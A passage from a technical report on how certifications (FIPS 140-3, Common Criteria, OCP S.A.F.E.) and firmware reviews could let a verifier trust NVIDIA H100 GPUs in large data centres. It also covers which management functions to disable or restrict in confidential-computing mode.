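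Even together, these certificates don't validate the whole server. Each covers only what is inside its own boundary, and the vendor must also decide where to set boundaries within each component. HPE, for example, has submitted "iLO 7" and "iLO 7 secure enclave" as two separate modules. No laboratory has to test how the modules interact, such as whether a validated management controller can send an unsafe command to a validated GPU. A Common Criteria evaluation may suit the server better, since the draft profile for general-purpose platforms covered several of these components together.

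### NVIDIA's H100 certificate

NIST validated the H100 on 28 July 2026 under certificate number 5446, which lists it as a hardware module named "H100 Tensor Core GPU". It had joined the list of modules under test almost two and a half years earlier, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the certification, gives the level as 2, which requires that tampering leave visible signs.

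The module's name doesn't establish its boundary, although it suggests the whole GPU, especially beside "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". The "hardware" type doesn't establish the boundary either, because NIST gives the same type to the Vera PSC and to Micron's sub-chip modules. Corsec mentions the H100's confidential computing and its ability to divide into several smaller GPUs, but only in a general product description, and it doesn't claim that the laboratory tested either feature.

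NIST's web page for each certificate has an "embodiment" field, which can distinguish a card from a chip but not a chip from a security block within it. A GPU card would normally be "multi-chip embedded" and a GPU chip "single chip", but a security block within a chip would also be "single chip". For an unrelated firmware module, NIST's *Certificate #4955* gives the embodiment as "Multi-Chip Stand Alone", the category for complete devices.

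NIST's list and Corsec's announcement leave open most of what a verifier needs to know. The details belong in the security policy, and anyone who relies on certificate 5446 should look there for all of these:

- The boundary. Does it enclose a security block, the chip or the card, and which of the GPU's processors are inside?
- The hardware versions. Do the part numbers include the plug-in card, the module for shared boards, or both?
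- The firmware versions. Does the policy name the GSP firmware as well as the VBIOS?
- The approved services. Do they include running ordinary programs on the compute cores, or producing signed attestation reports?
- The required settings. Does approved mode depend on confidential-computing mode, and does it rule out the developer version with its protections off?
- The excluded components. Are the compute cores, the memory or any of the small processors among them?
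- The caveats. Does the certificate hold only "when operated in approved mode", or under other conditions too?

The certificates that NIST signs with the Canadian government cannot reliably replace the policy because they sometimes omit the hardware and firmware versions. In one batch, NIST (2025) listed versions for certificate 5052 but left that column blank for 5051, 5053, 5054 and 5055.

The H100 certificate could be very useful or nearly irrelevant to the verifier in the data centre, depending on what it covers. If the boundary is the card, the policy names one GSP image, and approved mode requires confidential computing, then the verifier has a definite state to look for on each GPU. If the boundary is a security block and everything else is outside or excluded, the certificate shows that NVIDIA's cryptography passed its tests, but the validation did not examine the GSP firmware. The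 certificate's number, name, type and level are consistent with both cases.

### Blackwell, Instinct, TPUs and Caliptra

The H100 is the only data-centre GPU named in NIST's list of active validations. The list has no entry under the name of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, AMD's Instinct GPUs or Google's TPU accelerators. None of these appears by name in the late-November lists of modules at laboratories and modules under review either, although NIST leaves one entry off the laboratory list and nine off the review list. Searching for "Tensor" can mislead, because the Google modules with that word in their names encrypt storage and are unrelated to TPUs.

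An accelerator could contain a validated block under a name that nobody outside the company would recognise. Google, for instance, has certificates for modules called "Knuckle" and "River Redux", and neither name identifies a product. "TPU" doesn't appear on the list, so buyers can't point to a certificate for a TPU by name, but TPUs may still contain validated cryptography.

AMD's products show how unevenly certification can cover a single server. The validated module in its Genoa and Turin server CPUs is a cryptographic coprocessor. The owner of a server with two Turin CPUs and eight Instinct GPUs would have a validated module in each CPU, but could not point to a certificate for any of the GPUs. AMD also has its Versal chips at a laboratory. These are reconfigurable processors, and some versions can run AI models, but they are very different from the Instinct GPUs in large training clusters.

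Caliptra is an attempt to improve the block itself, through an open root-of-trust design that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it through the Open Compute Project. Its hardware design and firmware are public, so outsiders can read the code that checks and measures the rest of the chip's firmware, whereas the corresponding code on an H100 is closed. Caliptra's developers planned for FIPS certification and included the known-answer tests the standard requires.

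No module on NIST's lists has Caliptra in its name. Even if one did, each manufacturer that uses Caliptra would need its own certificate, because the sub-chip rules tie a validation to the chip that the laboratory tested. An open design should make those reviews easier to compare, and researchers could find mistakes that a single laboratory missed. But the firmware that Caliptra measures would remain outside the boundary and may be as closed as it is today.

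### What falls inside each boundary

The table applies the four possible boundaries to a server with eight Hopper GPUs, on the assumption that the security block consists of the FSP and its boot ROM and that the applicant excludes nothing.

| Part of the server | Security block | GPU chip | GPU card | Whole server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and FSP | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| GSP firmware | Outside | Runs inside, stored outside | Runs inside, stored outside | Inside |
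| VBIOS | Outside | Runs inside, stored outside | Inside | Inside |
| External root of trust, if present | Outside | Outside | Inside only if mounted on the card | Inside |
| GPU driver | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| BMC and system BIOS | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Switches between the GPUs | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Network adaptors and drives | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
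| Customer's workload | Outside | Runs inside, untested | Runs inside, untested | Runs inside, untested |

A certificate for the security block would give the verifier evidence that the design checks signatures correctly, if the laboratory tested that service. It would not cover the contents of the signed images, which include nearly all the software that manages the GPU.

A certificate for the chip would cover the GSP. It would not show whether the external controller took accurate measurements before the chip started, or whether the stored VBIOS was the version the laboratory tested. A certificate for the card could confirm the VBIOS version for the design, and might also cover the controller's measurements, depending on where the manufacturer put the controller.

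Certifying the GPU card would not verify the server's other components. An owner could load unreviewed firmware into the baseboard management controller (BMC) and all nine network adaptors, and every GPU card would still match its certificate. NVIDIA recommends connecting the DGX H100's BMC port to a dedicated network behind a firewall, which helps keep intruders out but does not stop the owner, who also runs that network.

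A server certificate would cover those neighbours but nothing beyond the server's network ports. Large training runs use many servers, so the switches between them would need separate evidence. The customer's workload would be as unproved as with the smallest boundary, because a laboratory can't test programs that customers haven't written yet.

The card is the smallest boundary worth asking for if a verifier mainly wants to know about GPU firmware. The security policy should name the GSP image, and the applicant should not exclude any processor that can load or change firmware. Separate certificates and direct checks are better for the BMC, switches and network adaptors, because a certificate for the whole server would go out of date whenever any of them needed a fix.

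## Reviewing the firmware and repeating the review after updates

Claim 1 is that someone competent reviewed a particular firmware image. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory examines firmware, but mostly to check whether the module meets the standard's requirements. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) calls this conformance testing.

### What a FIPS laboratory examines

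The test methods come from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, which turns the requirements into assertions, statements that must be true of the module. Each assertion is followed by the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps for the tester. For example, an officer must be able to erase the module's keys. The vendor documents where the module keeps each key and how the erase command works. The tester reads the documents, runs the command and confirms that the keys are gone.

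For a GPU, the work on the firmware would have four main parts:

- Algorithm tests. The product processes a large set of inputs, and NIST's algorithm programme compares the outputs with the correct answers. A mistake in the GPU's AES encryption would almost certainly show up here.
- Design documents. The laboratory reads descriptions of the boundary, interfaces, roles and services, along with a model of the module's states, such as "self-test" and "error", and the events that move it between them.
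- Source code. The vendor supplies code with comments that link it to the design. The tester looks up the parts that implement particular requirements, such as erasing keys.
- Integrity tests. The tester alters the firmware or its signature and confirms that the module rejects it.

The source-code review is easy to overestimate because it is narrower than a search for vulnerabilities. For example, a tester checks whether the function that erases keys overwrites all of them. Someone looking for vulnerabilities would ask what else an attacker could make that function do, and would also read the thousands of functions that have nothing to do with keys.

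### What the laboratory does not look for

The tester confirms that each of the module's services listed in the vendor's security policy works as described, but doesn't search for services the vendor left out. Suppose the GPU's management firmware had an undocumented command that made the GPU report half its true workload. The GPU could still pass every test, because the command wouldn't use cryptography or access any keys.

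Certification can also miss ordinary bugs. For software and firmware modules, the standard requires vendors to run automated tools that check for defects such as buffer overflows. This helps, but the check isn't independent, and the tools miss many kinds of mistakes. A flaw in the code that controls the GPU's clock speed might let an attacker take over the management processor without affecting any result in the laboratory's report.

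In 2010, the German security company SySS broke into encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The drives' AES encryption was sound, but the password program on the user's computer sent the drive the same unlocking message whatever the password was, so SySS could send that message itself. NIST pointed out that the flaw appeared to be in this program and not in the module it had certified, but the data on a lost drive was still exposed.

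### What Common Criteria adds

NVIDIA has a Common Criteria certificate for some of its vehicle software, which gives an idea of what a broader review of GPU firmware could involve. DRIVE OS is NVIDIA's operating system for car computers, and its virtualisation software keeps virtual machines on the same computer from interfering with each other. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, the Dutch scheme certified the virtualisation software on 19 February 2026 after an evaluation by the laboratory SGS Brightsight.

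The certificate is at EAL4+. Evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7, and each is a package of "assurance components" that specify what the developer and the evaluator must do. The plus sign means that NVIDIA added a component to the EAL4 package, in this case one for fixing flaws. The table lists the components that matter most for firmware.

| Component | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ADV_FSP.4 | A complete description of the interfaces to the security functions |
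| ADV_TDS.3 | A design that breaks the product down into modules |
| ADV_IMP.1 | Access to the source code of all the security functions, which the evaluator examines by sampling |
| ALC_CMC.4 | Automated controls so that only authorised people can change the product |
| ALC_TAT.1 | Well-defined development tools, with documented compiler options |
| ATE_IND.2 | The evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's tests and adds new ones |
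| AVA_VAN.3 | The evaluator looks for vulnerabilities, using the design and source code, and tries to exploit them |
| ALC_FLR.1 | Procedures for tracking and correcting flaws after release |

The biggest improvement on FIPS is the Common Criteria component AVA_VAN.3, because it requires a skilled outside evaluator to attack the product. An evaluator testing a GPU's management firmware this way might well find the clock-speed bug, and could also find the undocumented command if they happened to sample the right code.

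An AVA_VAN.3 evaluation only tests whether the product resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, the second of four grades, which assumes limited time, expertise and equipment. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have far more of all three. Certification at a higher level doesn't guarantee security either. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that Infineon security chips had been generating weak RSA keys for years, although some of the chips were certified at EAL5+ or above.

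Developers also have a lot of control over the scope of the evaluation. NVIDIA's security target, the document that defines what the evaluator assesses, excludes attacks in which a virtual machine runs malicious instructions against itself. This is reasonable for software meant to keep virtual machines apart. A security target for a GPU could just as easily exclude misleading utilisation reports, and a verifier would have to read the document to find out.

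The DRIVE OS certificate runs until February 2031, but it covers only version 6.0.9.3.1. The scheme uses maintenance updates to extend a certificate to a slightly changed version, and the sec-certs record shows none for this certificate. ALC_FLR.1 requires NVIDIA to have a process for correcting flaws, but it does not require outside review of the corrections.

### Reviews tied to a single release

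The Open Compute Project launched its S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023, partly because large cloud companies were each paying for reviews of the same devices. It works roughly as follows:

1. The device vendor hires a reviewer from a list that the project has approved.
2. The reviewer examines one firmware release, normally with access to its source code, and reports any vulnerabilities to the vendor.
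3. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
4. The reviewer signs and publishes a short, machine-readable report. It gives the product, the firmware version and hash, the scope of the review, and any vulnerabilities that remain, with their severity.

The hash makes S.A.F.E. a better fit for Claim 1 than FIPS or Common Criteria, because a verifier who receives an attestation report from a GPU could look for a review of that exact firmware. However, NVIDIA's download packages bundle images for several components, and the hash of a whole package won't match the hash that a GPU reports for its VBIOS. The review therefore has to list the hash of each image separately.

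The vendor still pays the reviewer and agrees on the scope with them. A report with no remaining vulnerabilities might follow two months' work by five people or two weeks' work by one, and the short version of the report doesn't show which. No reviewer can promise to find a hidden function that a capable programmer has disguised as a mistake. But S.A.F.E. reviewers do at least look for exploitable problems throughout the agreed scope, including in parts without cryptography.

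### Connecting the source code to the shipped file

Reviewers read the firmware's source code, not the compiled binary that the GPU runs. If the vendor submits one version of the source and ships a binary built from another, the review doesn't cover the code that runs. Voting-machine laboratories avoid this problem by building the program themselves. Reproducible builds let several parties each build the program and compare the resulting binaries.

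A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Most builds aren't reproducible by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert things like the time, the folder name or a random identifier. The vendor has to remove these or set them to constant values, and record the exact version of every tool.

The reviewer can then compile the source on a separate machine and hash the result. Only the vendor has the signing key, so the reviewer compares the images without their signatures and then checks that the vendor's signature is valid for the image. If the firmware is encrypted, the reviewer has to compare the unencrypted images. A match shows that the shipped file came from the reviewed source, unless both parties used the same compromised compiler. Checking that compiler with a second, independently written one can reduce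 this risk.

The vendor can do all of this without publishing its code. NVIDIA publishes the source for its Linux kernel driver but distributes the GSP firmware only as a binary. It could let a S.A.F.E. reviewer rebuild the GSP image under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its hash. Outsiders would then have to trust the reviewer, rather than NVIDIA, to confirm that the source and binary match.

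### What happens to a certificate when the firmware changes

A patched version has to go back through the programme before it counts as validated. The 2024 edition of NIST's manual, which NIST has since replaced, lists 12 kinds of submission. Several are for matters such as a vendor's new name or a new enclosure. Four could apply to a firmware patch:

- A non-security-relevant change leaves everything that the standard covers unaffected. The laboratory confirms this, and NIST adds the new version to the certificate.
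- A CVE submission fixes a published vulnerability. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue in which each flaw has a number.) The laboratory checks the fix and repeats the tests that it could affect.
- An update covers security-relevant changes to a module that is otherwise much the same. NIST has traditionally drawn the line at about 30% of the security-relevant features.
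- A full submission covers anything bigger and amounts to starting again.

Under the manual, full submissions and updates share one queue and everything else is handled separately, so vendors have a strong incentive to avoid filing either. The CVE route is the obvious choice for an urgent patch, but it suits patches that contain little besides the fix, and vendors like to bundle fixes with other changes. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.07.1* (2024) describes a release that added support for a new GPU, a power-limiting feature and updates through a web page. If such a release also fixed a vulnerability in a certified module, the vendor might have to split it in two or take the slower route.

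"Non-security-relevant" also has a narrower meaning than a verifier might assume. A change to how the GPU measures its own utilisation could qualify, since no cryptography depends on it. NIST would then add the new version to the certificate, and the verifier would see a validated version even though nobody had studied the change most relevant to the verifier.

The standard distinguishes between loading new firmware and replacing the complete image. After a complete replacement, the module counts as entirely new and must erase its keys before the new image runs. Ordinary firmware loading can leave the rest of the module in place. The distinction matters for an H100 because the driver supplies the GSP firmware at every start while the boot ROM stays the same. It affects what happens to the keys and which paperwork the vendor files. In both cases, the module stays validated only if the loaded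 version has itself been validated.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate normally lasts five years and then moves to NIST's historical list. It can move sooner if NIST withdraws approval from an algorithm that the module relies on. Agencies aren't supposed to buy historical modules for new systems, but they can keep using existing ones after assessing the risk. To reduce its backlog, NIST introduced interim validation, in which it relies more on the laboratory's work and issues a two-year certificate. This can get a module its first certificate sooner, but it doesn't speed up the review of later patches.

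Firmware with an active certificate can therefore still have known flaws. If a researcher published a serious bug in a validated GPU, the certificate could easily stay active while NVIDIA prepared a fix.

### The H100's 29 months

Snapshots of NIST's lists show how long the first validation of a data-centre GPU took. NIST lists a module as under test once the vendor has a contract with a laboratory and the laboratory has the module and its documents. The module moves to a second list, for modules in process, when the laboratory submits its report.

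- The H100's original date on the under-test list was 22 February 2024, as sec-certs recorded in August 2025.
- By 30 November 2025, the H100 was still on that list, but sec-certs now recorded its date as 25 August 2025.
- By 10 February 2026, it was waiting for NIST's review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026).
- On 25 July 2026, sec-certs showed that NIST was still dealing with the comments on the report.
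- NIST validated it on 28 July 2026.

The first and last dates are 29 months apart. The laboratory submitted its report between the end of November 2025 and 10 February 2026, so the H100 spent 21 to 24 months at the first stage and five and a half to eight months with NIST.

The new date in August 2025 makes it unclear how long the testing took. NVIDIA may have restarted the testing with different firmware or hardware, or changed its contract, or someone may have corrected the entry. If the testing restarted, the successful attempt took 11 months, but a verifier who had been waiting for a validated GPU since February 2024 still waited 29 months.

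Other modules suggest that much of NIST's stage is spent waiting for the review to begin. The security engine in an Amazon server card took 377 days from submission to finalisation in June 2026, and 329 of those passed before the review began, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module. An Intel networking module waited for 250 of its 341 days, according to its sec-certs entry. More recently, NVIDIA's Vera PSC waited only 26 days, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs. The queue seems to be moving much faster, although this is only one small module.

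### What NVIDIA released in the meantime

NVIDIA kept updating the H100 throughout the 29 months. Its DGX server firmware version numbers give the year and month of each release. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists seven releases numbered from September 2024 to July 2026, and there were two more in July and August 2024. That makes at least nine, and an undated earlier version might add another.

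The GPU's own card firmware changed less often. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists the H100's VBIOS as 96.00.A5.00.01 in August 2024. *Version 25.10.1* lists 96.00.DA.00.0C in October 2025, and the July 2026 guide lists the same version. The 96.00.D9 series came between these two. These documents show at least three VBIOS versions in two years, with the last one in use for at least nine months.

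HGX firmware is the package for the board that holds the eight GPUs. It includes the VBIOS and the firmware for the switches and controllers around the GPUs. NVIDIA's compatibility notes list versions 1.6.0, 1.7.0, 1.7.1 and 1.8.0 for Hopper GPUs, and the July 2026 package is 1.9.0, which makes at least five versions. NVIDIA doesn't date all of them, and the earliest might predate the testing.

Driver releases are harder to count because NVIDIA maintains several branches at once. Its notices name at least four versions from this period (550.90.12, 550.127.05, 580.65.06 and 580.126.16), and the total is much higher. These releases matter for certification because the GSP firmware usually comes with the driver. A certificate that named only the VBIOS could have stayed current from October 2025 to July 2026, but one that also named a GSP image could have gone out of date with the next driver.

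Drivers can also change how the firmware behaves without replacing it. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* (2026) describes a temporary fix that reduces how often one of the GPU's small processors sends updates to the FSP, from every 20 milliseconds to once an hour. The driver turns the fix off if it detects corrected firmware. A reviewer who studied only the firmware would misunderstand how the two processors interact.

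### Patching or staying validated

The owner of the 4,000 GPUs can either install each release and stop running the validated version, or keep the validated version and go without the fixes. The delay comes from the review, since installation is quick. As of July 2026, NVIDIA estimates about 11 minutes for a server's GPU tray and just under 70 minutes for the rest of the server if the components update in parallel.

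Suppose that a certificate covered everything in a DGX release and that NVIDIA submitted each release for validation the day it came out. An owner who installed each release that same day would have run validated firmware only after that release was validated and before the next one replaced it. The gaps between the nine releases were 1, 1, 7, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 4 months.

| Time to validate each release | Comparable case | Share of July 2024 to July 2026 on validated firmware |
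|---|---|---|
| 29 months | The H100's whole validation | 0% |
| 12 months | The Amazon module's time with NIST | 0% |
| 3 months | Hypothetical | 25% |
| 1 month | Hypothetical | 67% |
| 1 week | Hypothetical | 92% |

Any process that takes seven months or more gives this owner no coverage, because every certificate would arrive after a newer release. A three-month process would leave the owner running unvalidated firmware three-quarters of the time. These figures overstate the time without coverage for a certificate with a smaller boundary, since several of the nine releases didn't change the VBIOS. Driver updates would add to that time if the certificate names the GSP firmware.

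Staying put has its own costs. An owner who froze everything in February 2024 would have been at least nine server releases behind when the certificate arrived, and some of the missing changes affect exactly the features that a verifier needs:

- H100s can develop memory faults that NVIDIA repairs by permanently disabling a memory channel. NVIDIA warns that drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair, so a healthy GPU can fail attestation. That driver also fixed a high-severity flaw, CVE-2024-0126, which could give a privileged attacker further permissions.
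- Hosting several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, requires at least HGX firmware 1.8.0 on an H100, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.
- Firmware 1.6.0 has a fault that can make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up in one of its protected modes. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends 1.7.0 instead.
- Driver 580.126.16 won't start on some Hopper GPUs if the VBIOS is too old.

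Owners can't always return to an earlier firmware version. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on GPUs that use its Secure AI features. If a certificate named 1.7.1, an owner who had already installed 1.8.0 would have no supported way to return to the validated version.

The H100's certificate was already behind NVIDIA's current firmware on the day it was issued, but how far behind depends on which version the laboratory tested. If it tested the February 2024 version, at least nine server releases had followed. If NVIDIA restarted with new firmware in August 2025, four releases had followed. The security policy names the tested version, and a verifier should compare that version with NVIDIA's current release before asking an owner to match it.

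For most buyers, patching is the better choice, and NIST recommends it. The case for patching is even stronger when the owner might want to deceive the verifier. Such an owner could stay on the validated version because it has a published flaw, use the flaw to take control of the GPU's management processor, and cite the certificate as proof of good behaviour. A rule that only required validated firmware would allow this, so the verifier must remove old versions from its list of accepted firmware as well as add new ones.

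### Can reviews keep up?

NIST is trying to reduce the delay mainly through automation. It already tests algorithms automatically, using a server that sends inputs to the vendor or laboratory and checks the results they return. A project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence aims to extend automation to the rest of the module by letting laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format that software can check.

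This should help most with repetitive work, such as rerunning hundreds of tests after a small patch. It would have had less effect on the H100's first validation, which spent at least 21 months on the under-test list before NIST received the report. Automation might shorten that stage too, but someone still has to write the documents, read the source code and inspect the hardware. Conformance testing could also still miss the hidden utilisation command, even if it took a week instead of 29 months.

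Another approach is to review every release through a program like S.A.F.E. After a thorough first review, the reviewer reads only the differences between the old and new source code, rebuilds the image and signs a report for the new hash. A patch that changes 200 lines might take days to review. This is the most promising option for Claim 1, because it produces evidence about the firmware that the GPU runs. It depends on the vendor giving the same reviewer access to its source code for years, and on somebody repeating the full review occasionally, since a series of harmless-looking changes can add up to a vulnerability.

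NVIDIA could also hold back each release until the review was finished. Every official version would then have been reviewed, but customers would wait longer for fixes. A week's delay might be tolerable for a routine release, but it would be hard to defend if attackers were already exploiting the flaw being fixed.

A certificate that covers only a small security block lasts longer, but only because it covers so little of what changes. It makes sense to get a FIPS certificate for the block that checks signatures and protects keys, and also to review each release of the GSP firmware and VBIOS.

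Even then, the verifier needs a rule for emergencies. The verifier could accept an urgent patch for 30 days on the manufacturer's signature alone, then require a signed review of that exact image. If updates came at the pace of the nine DGX releases, a 30-day review would usually finish before the next one arrived. During those 30 days, however, 4,000 GPUs might run code that nobody outside the manufacturer has read, so a verifier who doesn't trust the manufacturer's signing key couldn't accept the rule as it stands.

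## Which management functions to disable, restrict or leave on

Reviewers examine firmware in a particular configuration, and Claim 3 is that the device stays in that configuration. That depends on its management functions, which are the interfaces for configuring, updating, monitoring and debugging it. Nobody could run a data centre with all of them turned off, so a certifier has to decide which to disable, restrict or leave on.

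### A rule for deciding

A certifier should disable a function if authentication cannot adequately restrict it and it can do any of these things:

- change what code runs
- change or hide a setting that the device reports
- read protected state, such as keys or a customer's model.

Most disagreements will be about the word "adequately". A password on the BMC, the server's remote-management computer, keeps out intruders but not the owner, who chooses it. If the verifier suspects the owner, a signature check may be adequate where a password isn't, because the owner doesn't have NVIDIA's firmware signing key. The verdicts below assume a verifier who doubts the owner and trusts NVIDIA. A customer who worries only about outsiders could leave more functions on.

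Confidential-computing mode is a sensible starting point because it turns off several of these functions. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for it on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. In this mode, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine. The server's CPU protects that virtual machine's memory from the host, meaning the server's operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines. A verifier wants some of the same protections, but an owner can still misuse the GPU while keeping data confidential.

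### Debug ports, developer modes and performance counters

JTAG is a standard hardware connection for debugging chips. Depending on the chip, an engineer can use it to pause a processor, read its memory or change what it does next, so it can fail all three parts of the rule. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that confidential-computing mode disables JTAG. The certifier should still ask whether turning the mode off re-enables the port. If it does, the port's security depends on how well the mode setting is protected.

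A certified configuration should exclude CC-DevTools, the developer version of the mode, because it exposes information that the full mode hides. This is true under both of NVIDIA's conflicting descriptions. NVIDIA has described CC-DevTools as a partial mode with "security protections disabled", while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encryption stays on and only the performance counters become available. A laboratory could test which description is correct.

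In the full mode, the driver refuses workloads until someone sets a "ready" bit, normally after attestation. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that this bit is already set in developer mode. Attestation would fail in that mode, but a customer who skipped it could start work without noticing that the GPU was in developer mode. Even in the full mode, the bit doesn't prove that anyone checked the GPU. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers to set it with a single command after each reboot.

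Performance counters are hardware tallies of GPU activity, such as memory reads. Someone who can read them may be able to infer what a customer is running, so the full mode turns them off. The rule supports turning them off, but verifiers then lose possible evidence about the workload.

Developers lose more, because the mode's firewalls block profiling tools such as Nsight Systems (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's guide to running these systems also advises against relying on CUDA's usual function for timing GPU work, because its results are inaccurate. A company could keep a few unverified servers for finding slow code and run the finished program on verified ones, but this won't help with a problem that appears only in the full mode.

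### Firmware updates and rollback

An update changes what code runs, which is the first thing the rule forbids, but disabling updates would leave every known flaw in place. The signature check allows updates to be restricted instead. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can try to flash a different VBIOS and describe secure boot as the defence.

Old images with valid signatures are still a danger. NVIDIA counts software rollback among the attacks the mode should resist, but its compatibility notes describe some downgrades as "not supported", which could mean that the GPU rejects the older image or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. The laboratory should attempt these downgrades to see whether the GPU blocks them.

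A minimum version, like the VSN on the nShield 5s, is the right way to restrict firmware downgrades. But an operator who installs a bad release can't go back to an earlier one if the minimum has been raised above it. So I would raise the minimum a few weeks after each routine release, and immediately when an older release has a serious flaw.

### The baseboard management controller

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a technician logged into the BMC can use the server as if sitting in front of it and can read the GPU's performance counters. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes the DGX H100's version of Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The interface can change user accounts, BIOS settings and the boot order, and is protected by an ordinary username and password.

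In confidential-computing mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs let the BMC read only anonymous data about the card's health. This protects customers' data well, but it doesn't restrict the BMC's other functions. The BMC can still alter the BIOS, restart the server from another disk, or turn off confidential-computing mode.

Under this rule, temperature readings, inventories, fault logs and power control can stay on, since none of them changes code or settings. The BMC should reject changes to the BIOS, start-up order and GPU mode unless the request carries a second signature from someone outside the owner's control. If the BMC can't check a second signature, the certifier should have the functions that make these changes disabled.

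### Host access to control registers

The host controls a GPU partly through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. They appear to the host as a block of memory addresses called BAR0. When confidential-computing mode is off, the host's administrators can read and change registers freely and can reach the GPU's main memory through similar blocks. When the mode is on, a firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the registers.

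NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of what stays visible, so Gu and colleagues measured it on an H100. Their program simulated an attacker on the host by reading all 16 megabytes of BAR0, four bytes at a time, in each mode.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

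The scan is good evidence that the firewall works. The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The paper is also right to ask NVIDIA what the remaining fields do and why the host needs them, because nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm that they are all as harmless as a temperature reading.

Not all of the 1,042 are necessarily weaknesses, because a field that returns a value might reveal nothing useful. The number of accessible registers could also be higher, because a zero can mean that the firewall blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that an accessible register contained zero.

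The scan only read registers, so it couldn't show which ones the host can change, which matters at least as much under the rule as which ones it can read. The scan also didn't cover other routes into the GPU, such as SMBus, a slow management connection on the H100 card that NVIDIA (2022) lists as supporting direct access. The test GPU's VBIOS, 96.00.61.00.01, has a lower version number than any in NVIDIA's DGX guides since August 2024, so newer firmware might give different results.

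A certification laboratory could run a better test if NVIDIA supplied a list of every register that should stay accessible, with its purpose and whether the host can write to it. The laboratory would repeat the scan, try writing to each address on a GPU it could risk breaking, and investigate anything missing from the list. It should rerun the test for each firmware release, which takes little work once the program exists.

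Commands from the driver take another path, through queues in memory that the host can see. Gu and colleagues found that the mode encrypts the commands but leaves most of the queue-management information readable, a problem that a scan of the registers would not have found. An attacker could alter this information to repeat, reorder or drop commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's operations.

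### Partitions and links between GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one H100 into up to seven smaller GPUs for separate users. An owner could use it to change what a report about "the GPU" refers to, and weak isolation could let one user learn about another. NVIDIA's operations guide lists MIG as unsupported in confidential-computing mode, so it should stay disabled for now. Companies with many small jobs will therefore need a whole GPU for each one.

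Links between GPUs are harder to restrict because large models depend on them. A GPU that can read another's memory can read protected state, and an unreviewed GPU should not have that access. NVIDIA handles this differently in each generation:

- A Hopper GPU in the single-GPU mode has no direct access to other GPUs.
- Eight Hopper GPUs can work together in a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight, and the four switches between them, to one virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, this mode leaves out encryption on the NVLink connections to improve performance, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.
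- Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, so the customer doesn't have to trust the switches to keep it secret.

The rule allows links among GPUs that have all passed attestation. On Hopper, the switches must pass too. NVIDIA's default way of dividing larger NVLink systems into groups helps a little. NVIDIA notes that a GPU needs a reset when it moves between groups, and the verifier could require the GPU to pass attestation again at that point.

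Training across several servers is a bigger problem. The late-2025 operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. This feature lets a network card move data directly to or from a GPU's memory. Without it, data has to pass through the server's main memory, which is likely to slow down the large training runs that a regulator might care about most.

### Power limits and error reports

An operator can set the H100 card's power limit anywhere from 200 to 350 watts. This changes the GPU's speed but not its code, so the setting stays on under the rule. Across 4,000 cards, the difference between the lowest and highest limits is 600 kilowatts, and an operator may need to adjust the limit to avoid overloading the building's power supply. The GPU should report the limit, because a verifier might use power readings to estimate how much computing took place. Firmware should also reject voltages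 and clock speeds outside the tested range.

Error reporting should stay on too. With the mode on, the GPU's management processor encrypts reports of memory faults before they leave the GPU. Gu and colleagues deliberately triggered such faults and found only a minor leak, which revealed when a new fault had occurred.

GPUs use error-correcting code (ECC) to detect and repair flipped bits in memory. According to Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi*, a copy of the manual for NVIDIA's command-line tool, an administrator can change the ECC mode, effective at the next reboot, and reset the error counts at any time. The certified configuration should keep ECC on and make the GPU record each reset, because an owner could otherwise erase the evidence that a GPU had been unreliable.

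### The switch for confidential-computing mode

All the mode's protections depend on the switch that turns it on and off. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can change each GPU's mode as needed.

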